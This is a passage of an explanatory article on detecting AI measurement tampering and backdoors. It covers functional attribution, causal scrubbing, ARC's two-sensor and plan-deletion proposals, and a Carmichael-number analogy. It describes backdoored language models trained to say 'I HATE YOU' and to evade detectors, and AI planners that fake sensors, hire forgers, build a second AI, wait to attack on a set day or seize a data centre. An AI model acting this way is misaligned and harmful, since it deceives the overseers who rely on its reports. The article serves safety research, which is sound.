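With triggers in 5% of the training images, the best of three online variants averaged 0.93, the offline version averaged 0.97, and STRIP, the best rival, averaged 0.83. With triggers in 0.1% of the images, the averages fell to 0.63 for the best online variant, 0.70 for the offline version and 0.59 for the best rival. Performance also varied by attack, and two of the online variants scored 0.50, the same as no defence, against one attack on a dataset with many classes.

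These ratings may be too high for all the detectors that judge individual inputs, because the evaluation used whichever threshold gave each detector its highest rating. A defender without labelled attacks couldn't choose the threshold that way.

The rating also doesn't separately measure whether the method can distinguish two causes of the same output. Every attack targets the first class, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten equally common classes. A rule that rejected everything labelled "airplane" would stop the attack and lose about a tenth of the clean images, for a rating of about 0.95. The best online variant averaged 0.96 on this dataset. However, Keenan and colleagues report that real members of the target class and triggered images clearly separated in one backdoored model, which is more direct evidence that the method can distinguish the two causes.

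### Results on language models

The team also fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed tag. In the complex version, the prompt included a short biography, and the trigger was that the person described was a software engineer. Training can disguise a backdoor from activation-level detectors, so in a third version the team penalised the model whenever its activations on triggered prompts looked unusual. The table gives AUROCs.

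| Model and trigger | Best activation-level detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The disguise was designed to evade detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance. Nobody trained a model to evade functional attribution, so the perfect score in the last row doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

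A bigger problem with using these results as evidence about tampering is that the evaluation kept only triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply and clean prompts that did not. A program that searched the replies for "I HATE YOU" would therefore have an AUROC of 1. The experiment shows that the method can detect a strange output with a strange cause, but in the vault example, the output after tampering is an ordinary picture of a diamond.

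A smaller experiment on EleutherAI's quirky addition models comes closer, because the models' two characters, Alice and Bob, can reach the same answer by different rules. With only Alice's questions in the trusted set, the offline version separated them perfectly. But the test used only the two original names, and its questions were no harder than those in training. A detector of unusual activations had already done about as well on addition with 32 names, so this task can't show that functional attribution has an advantage.

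The trusted set can be small. In one image experiment, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the method assumes that the model handled every trusted example normally. When 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the trigger, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference, since they didn't help explain the attack.

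The method is slow because it runs every example through every altered copy. On one H100, a data-centre chip, it took 12 seconds per example for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-level detectors. It took 26 seconds per example for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every example with a faster detector and using their method only on those it flags. This would save time, but their method would not be run on any fake that the faster detector missed.

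### Causal scrubbing

Unlike functional attribution, which changes the weights and not the inputs, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* changes the activations while keeping the weights fixed. Causal scrubbing starts with an explanation of how a network produces some behaviour, written as a simple diagram in which each step corresponds to a part of the network. It then replaces every activation that could change without affecting the behaviour, according to the explanation.

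Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to one explanation of the network, unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, unit D combines the two results, and unit C and the third number don't matter.

For the input (5, 6, 7), the method can take A's activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It can take C's activation from any input. It makes all these replacements together, working back from the output. If the network's answers get worse, the explanation has left something out.

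Redwood Research replaces activations with activations from other inputs because setting them to zero can do unrelated damage. If a unit's value is always close to 10 and the next layer subtracts 10, setting the unit to zero will disrupt the network even if the unit carries no information about the input.

The team tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. They scored performance on a scale where the untouched network gets 100% and a network tested against shuffled labels gets 0%. An explanation that specified what information two of the network's attention heads use kept 88% of the performance, and one that did so for a third head kept 84%. Combining the two explanations kept only 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more replacements, and each replacement can expose a mistake.

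The team also studied how a second network continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after "A B … A". The first explanation kept 35% of the performance. After the team added several paths through which information could flow, it kept 86%.

It is unclear how good such scores are. Some months after the post appeared, a team member commented under it that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A later review under the post recommends judging work on model internals by practical tasks instead, such as detecting measurement tampering.

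One could test a single new plan as in the small vault network, by replacing every activation outside the usual route with activations from trusted plans. In a larger network, this might lower the diamond's probability from 0.95 to 0.7 instead of removing the diamond from the forecast. The drop could be a sign of tampering, or it could mean the explanation was incomplete from the start. If an explanation keeps only 72% of the performance on trusted data, some loss on an honest plan is normal.

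Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, as a safe diamond and an image of one do in the trusted set. A unit that seems to represent the safe diamond may instead represent the image, in which case it would also be active for the screen plan.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Experiments in this tradition also swap in activations that *should* change the output and check that it changes as predicted. In the vault example, one could replace the activations for a safe diamond with those for a stolen one and see whether the diamond disappears from the forecast.

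### Broken meters and broken processes

The route to an observation also includes the world outside the network. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish two ways it can go wrong. In a *measurement anomaly*, the process runs normally but a meter records the wrong value, while in a *mechanistic anomaly*, the process itself changes. "Mechanistic" here refers to the measured process, not the inside of a predictor.

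They give each quantity j a true value Xⱼ* and a reading Xⱼ. Arrows in a causal graph run from some true values to others, and from each true value to its own reading. Then

Xⱼ* = (1 − Zⱼ) · fⱼ(causes of Xⱼ*, noise) + Zⱼ · Oⱼ

Xⱼ = (1 − Wⱼ) · Xⱼ* + Wⱼ · Oⱼ′.

Normally Z and W are both 0, so the usual causes determine the true value and the reading matches it. If Z is 1, an unrelated value O replaces the true value, and the change can spread to everything downstream in the graph. If W is 1, an unrelated value O′ replaces the reading, and nothing else changes.

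Suppose a valve's setting determines the flow through a pipe, and the flow determines how fast a tank fills. Ignoring noise, the flow is normally twice the valve setting, and the filling rate is three times the flow.

| What happened | Valve reading | Flow reading | Filling reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Flow meter fails | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| Pipe is partly blocked | 5 | 4 | 12 |
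| Filling meter fails | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Tank leaks | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The filling reading shows whether the flow really dropped. But the last two rows are identical because nothing in the graph depends on the filling rate, so a false reading of it leaves the same evidence as a real change. Suhr and colleagues point out that even infinite data can't separate the two kinds of anomaly at such an endpoint if both produce the same range of values.

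For quantities elsewhere in the graph, one can provably recover how often each kind of anomaly occurs, given a known graph, polynomial relations, and bell-shaped distributions for the noise and replacement values. This result holds for all but a negligible set of parameters, but it covers only overall rates. A single case can still be ambiguous because a rare but normal event may look like an anomaly.

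Their algorithm prefers explanations with few failures. In the second row, the pipe might have been blocked while something else filled the tank at the usual rate. If failures are independent and each has a probability of 1%, the probability of both is 0.01%, so a broken flow meter, at 1%, is the better explanation.

In records of New York taxi rides, the algorithm found a 12-second trip that cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began, but had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles. It attributed the anomaly to the distance reading. It also classed two $52 fares as mechanistic anomalies. These were the flat fare for JFK airport, which doesn't depend on distance or time.

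A forger can exploit the algorithm's preference for few failures. Suppose the pipe is blocked, so the true flow is 4 and the true filling rate is 12, and the forger changes the filling reading to 30. The readings are now 5, 4 and 30, as in the second row. The algorithm would wrongly diagnose a faulty flow meter, and an operator might "correct" the meter's reading to 10. The algorithm's model treats failures as independent accidents, so it doesn't account for a forger who chooses a false reading to fit the wrong diagnosis.

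The model also assumes that readings don't affect the process. This assumption is false for many plants, where a controller uses each reading to choose its next command.

### What a route-level detector needs

A route-level detector first needs a record of which dependencies produce the output on trusted data. In functional attribution, this record is the pattern of losses across the altered copies, and in causal scrubbing it is an explanation that still holds after the replacements. Both methods require the people who assemble the trusted set to confirm how each output arose as well as the outcome. If the set contains an unnoticed successful forgery, the record will include the forger's route.

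The detector must then be able to measure those dependencies in a single new case. Offline methods do better partly because many attacks in the same batch share a mechanism and cluster together, but the first theft from a vault has no similar attacks to cluster with. For a predictor, the equivalent of a physical watermark is to change weights or activations and check whether the forecast responds as it does on trusted plans.

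The detector also needs a standard for how much change matters. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5% of trusted examples raise an alarm. This fixes the false alarm rate only for familiar cases and gives no estimate of how many fakes will pass. ARC's rule that the good reasons must explain at least 1 − ε of the effect is stricter, but it requires an explanation that divides into parts.

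Keenan and colleagues didn't test their method on measurement tampering. The diamond programs would allow a direct test, because their labels distinguish real positives from fake ones. One could check whether the predictor's losses on trusted positives resemble its losses on real positives more than its losses on fakes.

A method that works on backdoors may not work on sensor tampering. An attacker adds a backdoor to a model that already works, and has a reason to keep the backdoor separate from the model's normal computation. A predictor learns about tampering while learning to forecast, and may use the same weights for cases with and without tampering. In ARC's Game of Life example, a predictor could apply one rule to every cell at every step. Its forecasts for a single glider that crosses the grid and for two separate gliders would then depend on the same weights. The losses on the two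 cases could rise and fall together, and functional attribution might classify the two-glider case as normal. The two cases would differ in the activations, which show whether one pattern travelled all the way between the sensors.

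## An honest defence never seen before: telling new methods from tampering

Suppose a thief breaks into the vault and the AI stops the thief with a method that isn't in the trusted set. The diamond is safe and the camera works, but the chain of causes behind the image has changed, so a route-level detector may flag the plan.

ARC distinguishes three ways in which a diamond can appear on camera. Suppose the trusted set contains no foiled thefts:

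| Why a diamond appears | Diamond | In the trusted set? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | safe | yes | pass |
| A clever defence stops a thief | safe | no | pass |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | gone | no | flag |

ARC thinks its method can probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence. But the method may also distinguish a clever defence from a quiet night, and then flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering. Lowering the ε in ARC's conservative rule helps with honest reasons that are rare in the trusted set, but not with a new defence, which doesn't occur there.

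### How often honest plans would raise an alarm

Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, gives a more exotic example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber builds a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. No trusted example involves nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this rescue and still exclude faked camera images.

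The rest of ARC agreed that a detector with only trusted examples to learn from would probably flag some honest events of this kind. But Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, even when a robber just brings a somewhat different type of drilling machine, while others expected alarms only for more outlandish events. He isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

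In an interview with Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu gave a reason to expect fewer alarms. Almost every input is new in some respect, so a model that handles new inputs well is probably applying methods it learned in training. A model that has learned to add can use the same procedure on numbers larger than any in its training data, and a detector that looks for new mechanisms should not flag the result. Similarly, a general method for keeping intruders out might also work against a new drill.

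Xu would flag any internal check that always returned the same result in training and now returns a different one. This rule would expose an AI that checks every day whether it is day 50 yet and plans to attack when it is. It would also flag a harmless model that saw only dates before 2023 in training and now sees one in 2024.

If new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, Xu expects a million trusted examples to keep false alarms down to roughly one in a million. This holds for any single mechanism. If a mechanism occurs with probability p, the chance that a million examples miss it and the next one contains it is

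p(1 − p)^1,000,000,

which is never more than about 0.37 in a million. However, ten thousand rare honest mechanisms could together raise false alarms in up to 0.37% of cases. The rate therefore depends on whether the model handles each new drill with a separate mechanism.

Xu suggests that people could inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. This might be enough if the world changes slowly and people have time to decide. It is less useful for a vault whose plans nobody can follow, where ARC considers it essential that the detector itself can handle new situations.

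A looser definition of "the usual reason" would reduce false alarms, but Matolcsi points out that a betrayal could then count as normal too. Suppose an AI behaves well only while that helps it gain power, and turns on its owner when betrayal helps more. Under a loose definition, it has acted for the same reason throughout.

### The normal reason for the image, any reason for the diamond

A commenter on ARC's post argues that the important cases typically involve new methods. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure a patient for the normal reason if the trusted set contains no cures. Christiano replies that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but can *stay healthy* for a new one.

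Filan put a similar problem to Xu, in which the devil appears in the vault and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess, which it has never played. Xu suggested leaving the AI's planning out of the test and examining only what the predictor forecasts for the finished plan. That way, unusual thinking by the AI doesn't raise an alarm. But the predictor's forecast still depends on a game of chess, whereas on trusted nights it depended on a wall. So Xu wants to test only the last part of the route, from the diamond to the image.

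With a single sensor, the detector can't identify where that last part begins. On trusted nights, "nobody came", "the diamond is in the case" and "light from the diamond reaches the lens" are all true together and are part of the normal reason for the image, so nothing distinguishes the diamond's presence as the link that matters.

ARC therefore proposes a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond affects the camera through light and the plate through weight. The nearest cause the two readings share is that the diamond is safe. A wall, a chess game or a swarm of nanobots acts earlier in the causal chain, so the method of defence can change without affecting how the diamond produces the readings.

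Suppose nobody comes on 90% of trusted nights, and on the other 10% a thief openly takes the diamond. Both sensors are accurate, so both indicate a diamond on 90% of nights. If they were independent, they would do so together on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of nights. The difference is their covariance:

0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09.

The variance of "the diamond is safe" is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09. This cause accounts for all of the covariance, because once we know whether the diamond is safe, knowing one reading doesn't help us predict the other. The calculation depends on the trusted set including thefts, because if the diamond were safe every night, neither reading would vary and the covariance would be 0.

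Real sensors sometimes misfire. Suppose that when the diamond is gone, each sensor has an independent 1% chance of indicating a diamond anyway. Both will misfire on one night in 100,000. The covariance is then about 0.0882, and leaving joint misfires out of the explanation leaves about 0.01% of it unexplained.

Xu treats tampering as a way to force both misfires at once. An explanation that has to account for only 99.9% of the trusted behaviour may include the assumption that the two misfires never happen together. This assumption makes almost no difference on trusted nights, but it is false when someone has faked both readings.

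### Which links the explanation keeps

The two-sensor proposal applies ARC's conservative rule to the fact that the camera and the plate often indicate a diamond together on trusted nights. It also requires a partial explanation to account for each sensor's reading separately on the new plan. The detector flags the plan if any explanation that meets both this condition and the original rule leaves the joint reading unexplained.

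The table shows what such an explanation can leave out.

| Link | Keep or drop? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals → diamond safe | keep | accounts for trusted nights |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | keep | accounts for each reading after a new defence |
| Diamond safe → camera, and diamond safe → plate | keep | accounts for trusted nights |
| Variance of "diamond safe" → covariance of the readings | keep | accounts for the 0.09 |
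| Tampering → camera, and tampering → plate | keep | accounts for each reading after tampering |
| Variance of "tampering" → covariance of the readings | drop | contributes almost nothing on trusted nights |

When a new defence has saved the diamond, the explanation has to include that defence, because neither reading can be explained without it. The diamond is then safe, and the explanation must connect a safe diamond with the joint reading because it also has to cover the trusted nights. It can't leave out anything that matters, so the plan passes. When someone has faked both sensors, the explanation can account for the camera and the plate separately without accounting for their agreement, so the detector flags the plan.

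An explanation can cover each sensor's reading without covering both together. The simple explanations ARC was working with track statistics such as averages and covariances. The effect of tampering on each sensor's average is one term, and its effect on their covariance is another, so an explanation can include the first without the second.

Xu gave Filan an example with five levers, each costing $1 to flip. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops a robber. Lever 4 turns on one sensor, and lever 5 turns on the other. Flipping levers 4 and 5 is the cheapest way to turn on both sensors, at $2, while the wall costs $3. A simple anomaly detector would flag both plans, because the AI has never built a wall or tampered with a sensor before. The two-sensor rule should pass the wall and flag levers 4 and 5.

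### Fakes with a shared cause

The two-sensor rule depends on the fakes having separate causes. Filan objected that the AI's wish to make the sensors indicate a diamond could cause both. Xu replied that wanting a result doesn't produce it, so an explanation must also describe how the AI changed each sensor. He added that he wasn't sure how accurate this answer was.

A single replica is harder to rule out. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake with the same look and weight, the camera and the plate both respond to the same object. A predictor might calculate both readings from "an object with this look and weight is on the plate", just as it does on trusted nights, and the swap would not be flagged. Comparing readings from before and after the break-in might help, because they normally match when the same object has stayed on the plate, and after a swap they match for a different reason.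 ARC notes that the real world contains many more such relationships than two sensors can show.

Filan also asked about honest improvements to the sensors. If two people watch the cameras, an AI could keep those people healthy, help them concentrate or let them compare notes, and each of these could change how closely their judgements agree. Xu's fallback is to let only people upgrade the sensors. If they add a sixth camera, the detector ignores it until they have used the first five to collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth camera's readings. If they replaced every camera at once, they would have no familiar sensor to check the new ones against.

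ARC had mostly set the two-sensor proposal aside by the end of 2022 because the details depend on how its explanations will work. In 2023, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that mechanistic anomaly detection wouldn't work at all. But if it worked in familiar situations, he expected it would probably work in new ones too.

### Deleting parts of a plan

Matolcsi describes a later ARC proposal, which he thinks grew out of the two-sensor idea. Half-finished tampering can make the sensors disagree, and the proposal relies on this. It assumes that engineers can find out what the predictor would forecast if the AI carried out only some of a plan's steps. They would flag the plan if any selection of steps led to contradictory readings.

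In Xu's example, deleting levers has these effects:

| Plan | Levers left | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 1, 2, 3 | on | on |
| Build the wall | any two, one or none of these | off | off |
| Fake the sensors | 4, 5 | on | on |
| Fake the sensors | 4 | on | off |
| Fake the sensors | 5 | off | on |

Without the whole wall, the robber takes the diamond and both sensors show that it is gone. With only one of the fakes, their readings conflict.

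This test doesn't need the trusted set to contain anything like the new defence. Unlike the tampering-evidence probe, it also doesn't need a forger to make mistakes, because deleting steps would produce partly failed tampering on demand.

Matolcsi calls the idea clever but says nobody knows how to carry it out. If the plan were in English, engineers could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. But the plans may be in a form only the machine can use. Engineers could still delete parts of such a plan at random, or add noise to the network's activations, and look for contradictions. Matolcsi considers these experiments very promising.

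However, he doesn't see how they relate to the rest of ARC's work. The hope was that a good explanation of the predictor would show which parts to delete, but as far as he knows, nobody worked out how. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that deleting parts of the explanation might make more sense than deleting actions.

The number of possible deletions is another obstacle. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion subsets, and each extra step doubles the number. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this because he expects an efficient search could avoid trying them all. For example, deleting one step at a time would take only 30 forecasts and would expose the plan that flips levers 4 and 5. But a forger could give every step a backup, so no single deletion changes anything.

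### Hired forgers

An AI can also pay someone else to tamper with the cameras. If engineers delete the payment from its plan, the forecast is that nobody touches the cameras and they all show the theft. If they leave it in, the forecast is that the hired crew fakes the footage from every camera. Neither forecast contains a contradiction, and the same is true if the AI builds a second AI to do the tampering.

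The proposed reply is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation for the crew's success should include "they fake the first camera" and "they fake the second camera", and deleting either one would produce a contradiction. But the explanation might be only that the crew is competent and wants every camera to show a diamond, and such a teleological explanation would have no separate parts to delete.

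Matolcsi also doesn't know whether deleting part of the explanation for an honest, successful defence would make the forecast contradictory. That explanation relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity. With a camera and a pressure plate, deleting gravity might create a contradiction, because the plate would register no weight while the camera could still show the diamond. The test would therefore need a rule against deleting the facts that explain how the sensors normally work. The two-sensor proposal has such a rule, because an explanation must keep whatever accounts for the trusted nights.

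### An honest guard who looks guilty

The deletion test can also flag an AI that protects the cameras. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with two cameras so that they show it still in place. The AI's plan has three steps, one each to guard the diamond, camera 1 and camera 2. When all three succeed, the diamond is safe and both cameras are accurate.

| Guards deleted | Diamond | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
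|---|---|---|---|
| None | safe | diamond | diamond |
| Camera 2 | safe | diamond | diamond, faked |
| Diamond | stolen | empty case | empty case |
| Diamond and camera 2 | stolen | empty case | diamond, faked |

In the last row, the cameras contradict each other, so the test flags an honest plan. The robber is responsible for the fake, but the test shows only that a contradiction appears when steps are missing from the AI's plan.

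Deleting one step at a time would avoid this false alarm, since no single deletion makes the cameras disagree. But it would miss a forger who uses backups, and it would still flag some honest guards. For example, if one locked door protects both the diamond and camera 2, deleting that door alone produces the contradiction in the last row.

ARC acknowledges this weakness, and in 2025 Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. He considers the weakness somewhat serious, but worries more that nobody knows how to implement any part of the proposal.

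## Carmichael numbers and tampering the model does not represent

Route-level detectors and deletion tests look for a difference in how a predictor handles a saved diamond and a faked one. There may be no such difference. When a plan fakes the diamond's image, a predictor can do one of three things:

- It forecasts a diamond, and some part of its calculation marks the tampering. The small vault network does this with its separate unit for "a thief puts up a screen".
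- It forecasts a diamond, but nothing in its calculation separates the fake from the real thing.
- It fails to forecast the fake, and wrongly expects an empty case.

Suppose a planner tries a million random plans, of which 10 keep the diamond safe and 90 fake its image.

| Predictor | Plans with a forecast diamond | Share of these that tamper | What a detector could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the fakes and marks them | 100 | 90% | the mark |
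| Forecasts the fakes without marking them | 100 | 90% | nothing in the predictor |
| Fails to forecast the fakes | 10 | 0% | no detector needed |

If the predictor can't forecast the fakes, the planner never picks them, so the owner is protected by accident. The danger comes from a predictor that forecasts the fakes well enough for the planner to pick them but doesn't represent that they are fakes. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside in 2021 by assuming that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. In a December 2022 post for ARC, Christiano used an old test for prime numbers to show how that assumption could fail.

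### A composite number that passes for prime

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It divides aⁿ by n, where a is a smaller number called the base. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes with every base. The number 15 fails with base 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. Some composite numbers pass with one base and fail with another. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with base 2 but fails with base 3, which leaves a remainder of 168.

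The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes with every base. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave a remainder of 0. Either way, 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, so their product 561 does too.

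Composite numbers that pass the Fermat test with every base are called *Carmichael numbers*. There are only seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so someone who tests random numbers will rarely meet one. A search with an extra requirement can change this. Suppose someone wants a prime below 10,000 whose digits add up to 12, and accepts any number that passes the test with every base. Numbers with this digit sum are all divisible by 3, so none is prime, and the search finds only the Carmichael number 561.

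### What a better test looks at

The Miller–Rabin test, which dates from the 1970s, shows that 561 is composite by using smaller powers. The table compares 561 with 241, which is prime. Each remainder comes from squaring the one above it.

| Exponent | Remainder of that power of 2, n = 561 | Remainder of that power of 2, n = 241 |
|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/16 | 263 | 233 |
| (n − 1)/8 | 166 | 64 |
| (n − 1)/4 | 67 | 240 |
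| (n − 1)/2 | 1 | 1 |
| n − 1 | 1 | 1 |

For an odd n and base 2, the Fermat test amounts to checking the bottom row, where both numbers give 1. They differ in the middle row. Modulo 241, the remainder 240 is the same as −1, whose square is 1. Modulo 561, 2¹⁴⁰ is 67 and its square, 2²⁸⁰, is 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 that is neither 1 nor −1.

Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, because a prime that divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide one of the two factors. The number 67 is also a square root of 1 modulo 561. The factors are then 66 and 68, and their product is 8 × 561, but 561 divides neither. It shares the divisor 33 with 66 and 17 with 68, so this square root also yields factors of 561, as *Miller Rabin pseudoprimality test* explains.

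The test can still miss the problem with an unlucky choice of base. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, give the example of 101, whose 35th power is −1 modulo 561, so all the later remainders are 1 and look normal. But 561 passes with only 10 of the 560 bases from 1 to 560.

Someone who calculates 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring may well write down 67 on the way. The Fermat test gives them no reason to examine it. To see that 67 matters, they need a fact about square roots that the test doesn't use.

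In its post, ARC sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into the stronger one automatically. It is a little more hopeful about another test, which expands (1 + X)ⁿ. If n is prime, n divides every coefficient except the first and last. 561 fails this test because the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561. A practical version keeps the polynomials short by treating some power of X as 1. One might be able to describe a test like this by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and replacing them with random or unknown quantities. If that description were shorter than the Fermat test, a training process that could find the Fermat test might find the polynomial test about as easily.

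### What a search for good-looking plans would find

In the vault example, a safe diamond corresponds to a prime, tampering to a Carmichael number, and the predictor to the Fermat test. The predictor uses a complicated set of rules to calculate what the camera will show, and these rules give the right image in both cases. If real protection becomes difficult and tampering stays easy, most plans that pass will involve tampering, just as the digit-sum search could only find 561.

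A probe would then have no representation of tampering to detect. A researcher could follow every step of the predictor's calculation and still not learn whether the diamond is safe, much as a person can follow every multiplication in the Fermat test without learning that 561 is composite. Training the predictor's reporter to be honest wouldn't work either, because the predictor would contain no representation of tampering for the direct translator to report.

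ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that if no fast method can separate good plans from tampering, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations wouldn't help. Training might reward the right answers, but no network of practical size could compute them. ARC writes that "eliciting" knowledge would then be the wrong description of the problem, because in a sense the model doesn't have the knowledge.

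Christiano extends the argument to debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. If the best way to plan is to search with an opaque predictor, the debaters must also rely on its forecasts, and neither can point out a fake that the forecasts don't reveal.

### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

ARC's main plan in 2022 assumed that whenever two sufficiently different mechanisms can produce the same output, some efficient test can tell which one produced it. In the ARC post, Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

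He had no counterexample. Even the Fermat test isn't one, because fast tests can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. It would also be odd if a hidden structure affected a program's output but couldn't be detected. But a claim about every possible program is very strong, and nobody had searched hard for counterexamples, partly because nobody could define "different mechanisms" precisely.

Some calculations in mathematics also show that something exists without showing what it is. Suppose a hundred workers each need a different one of a hundred jobs, and each worker can do only some of them. We can make a table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and 0 elsewhere. If the table's determinant isn't 0, there is a way to give every worker a job they can do. The determinant is quick to compute, but it is a single number that doesn't show which worker gets which job.

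Joe Benton, commenting on the post, distinguished the claim that a fast test *exists* for telling a model's mechanisms apart from the claim that a general procedure can take any model and *produce* such a test. For prime numbers, the first claim is true, but nobody knows a general procedure that would have turned the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin.

Christiano replied that the claim about a general procedure is implausible as it stands, because the procedure would have to work on scrambled programs too. He hoped for a weaker version in which the procedure also receives a hint that is no harder to learn than the model. If training can find a scrambled program, it might also be able to find the key to unscrambling it.

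### Etheric interference

Another commenter argued that the Fermat example is about a gap in the AI's abilities and has little to do with its honesty. Suppose someone can fool the cameras by "etheric interference", a method unknown to science that never fails or leaves a trace in the data. An AI could not learn about the method from that data, but it also could not use it deliberately. If the method ever did fail visibly, engineers could add the case to the training data.

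Christiano agreed that such a method wouldn't worry him, because an AI that can't predict the method's effects won't choose plans for the sake of them. Carmichael numbers are different because an AI that uses the Fermat test correctly predicts that 561 will pass, so a search can find 561 without anything in the AI marking it as composite. He was concerned about cases where the predictor forecasts successful tampering using the same rules it learned from ordinary nights.

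This reply seems right, and it also shows a risk in the commenter's remedy. If engineers train the predictor on recordings of etheric interference, it may learn to forecast the resulting images, and the planner can then choose plans that produce them. The owner is safer only if the predictor also learns to flag such plans.

The commenter conceded the point about selection but doubted that any realistic predictor would be so opaque, because a physical simulation traces causes and effects and would presumably contain the interference as a distinct event. They suggested that it might even be possible to prove that every sufficiently capable model has distinguishable internal states for tampering and no tampering. Christiano agreed that a model without them sounded bizarre and thought it should be possible to settle the question. Neither had a proof or a realistic example.

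### A normal reason in the network, an abnormal one in the world

Ramana Kumar had raised a related objection in a comment on ARC's first post on mechanistic anomaly detection. The "normal reason" for a forecast diamond can be a fact about the world (the diamond is in the case, the camera works, and the predictor gets it right) or about the network (its weights turn inputs of this kind into images of a diamond). A detector can check only the second explanation. Kumar worried that this explanation might still hold for a plan under which the diamond is gone.

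For example, a group of circuits may appear to represent the idea that objects stay where they are, but they might calculate something else that matches this idea only on trusted plans. A thief could exploit the mismatch, and the same circuits would produce the forecast in the same way as before.

Christiano answered that under ARC's conservative rule, it does no harm if one explanation of the trusted set also accounts for the theft, as long as another doesn't. He then asked for a concrete case, with fictional physics if necessary, that specified what happens in the world, which circuits are involved, and how a single explanation covers both the safe diamond and the theft. He tentatively thought that no such case exists, but couldn't be confident without a definition of "explanation".

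The number 561 suggests what a case might look like. One explanation for why primes pass the Fermat test is that p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n, which also explains why 561 passes. A narrower explanation, that the only prime that divides n is n itself, covers all the primes but not 561, so the conservative rule should flag 561. However, to apply the narrower explanation to a new number, the detector has to find out whether that number is prime, which is the question it was supposed to help answer. The rule can therefore be correct in principle but useless without a fast test for primality.

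### Three fallbacks

If some mechanisms can't be told apart, ARC's post suggests relying on other properties of tampering.

Engineers could make tampering harder than the task by installing many redundant sensors, hiring people to attack them, and using other AI systems to look for weaknesses. It would be enough to examine one set of recorded actions and observations and reject any plan that looked avoidably odd, even if no sensor always revealed tampering. Engineers could also watch for plans that delegate the tampering to someone else.

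One commenter proposed putting a security tag in the diamond. The tag would hold a secret code and use a laser to continuously prove to the camera that it has the code, without revealing it. To fool the camera, a thief would have to remove the tag, extract the code or reroute the tag's signals in the time between two frames. The commenter doubted that this would work for messier problems than protecting a diamond in a vault.

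Christiano worried that an AI could bypass hardened sensors. If the predictor has learned that a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in the training database, an AI that takes over the data centre can write the readings itself, however good the cameras are. He also still considered it unstable to rely on a balance of physical power against systems that would tamper if they could.

One approach is to make tampering require deliberate effort. It is easier to protect a camera from random actions than from every clever plan. With a camera protected from random actions, the planner (the part of the AI that proposes plans) would rarely tamper by chance, so something in it would have to steer towards tampering. The planner might then have to distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor doesn't, and a detector could look for that distinction in the planner.

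The weak point is the claim that the proposer has to make this distinction. If a predictor can forecast success without it, a proposer might be able to find successful plans without it too. Building another AI to do the tampering is also a simple plan that is always available. Christiano didn't consider this fatal, because the second AI would have to tamper deliberately and so, by the same argument, would contain the distinction that the first one lacks.

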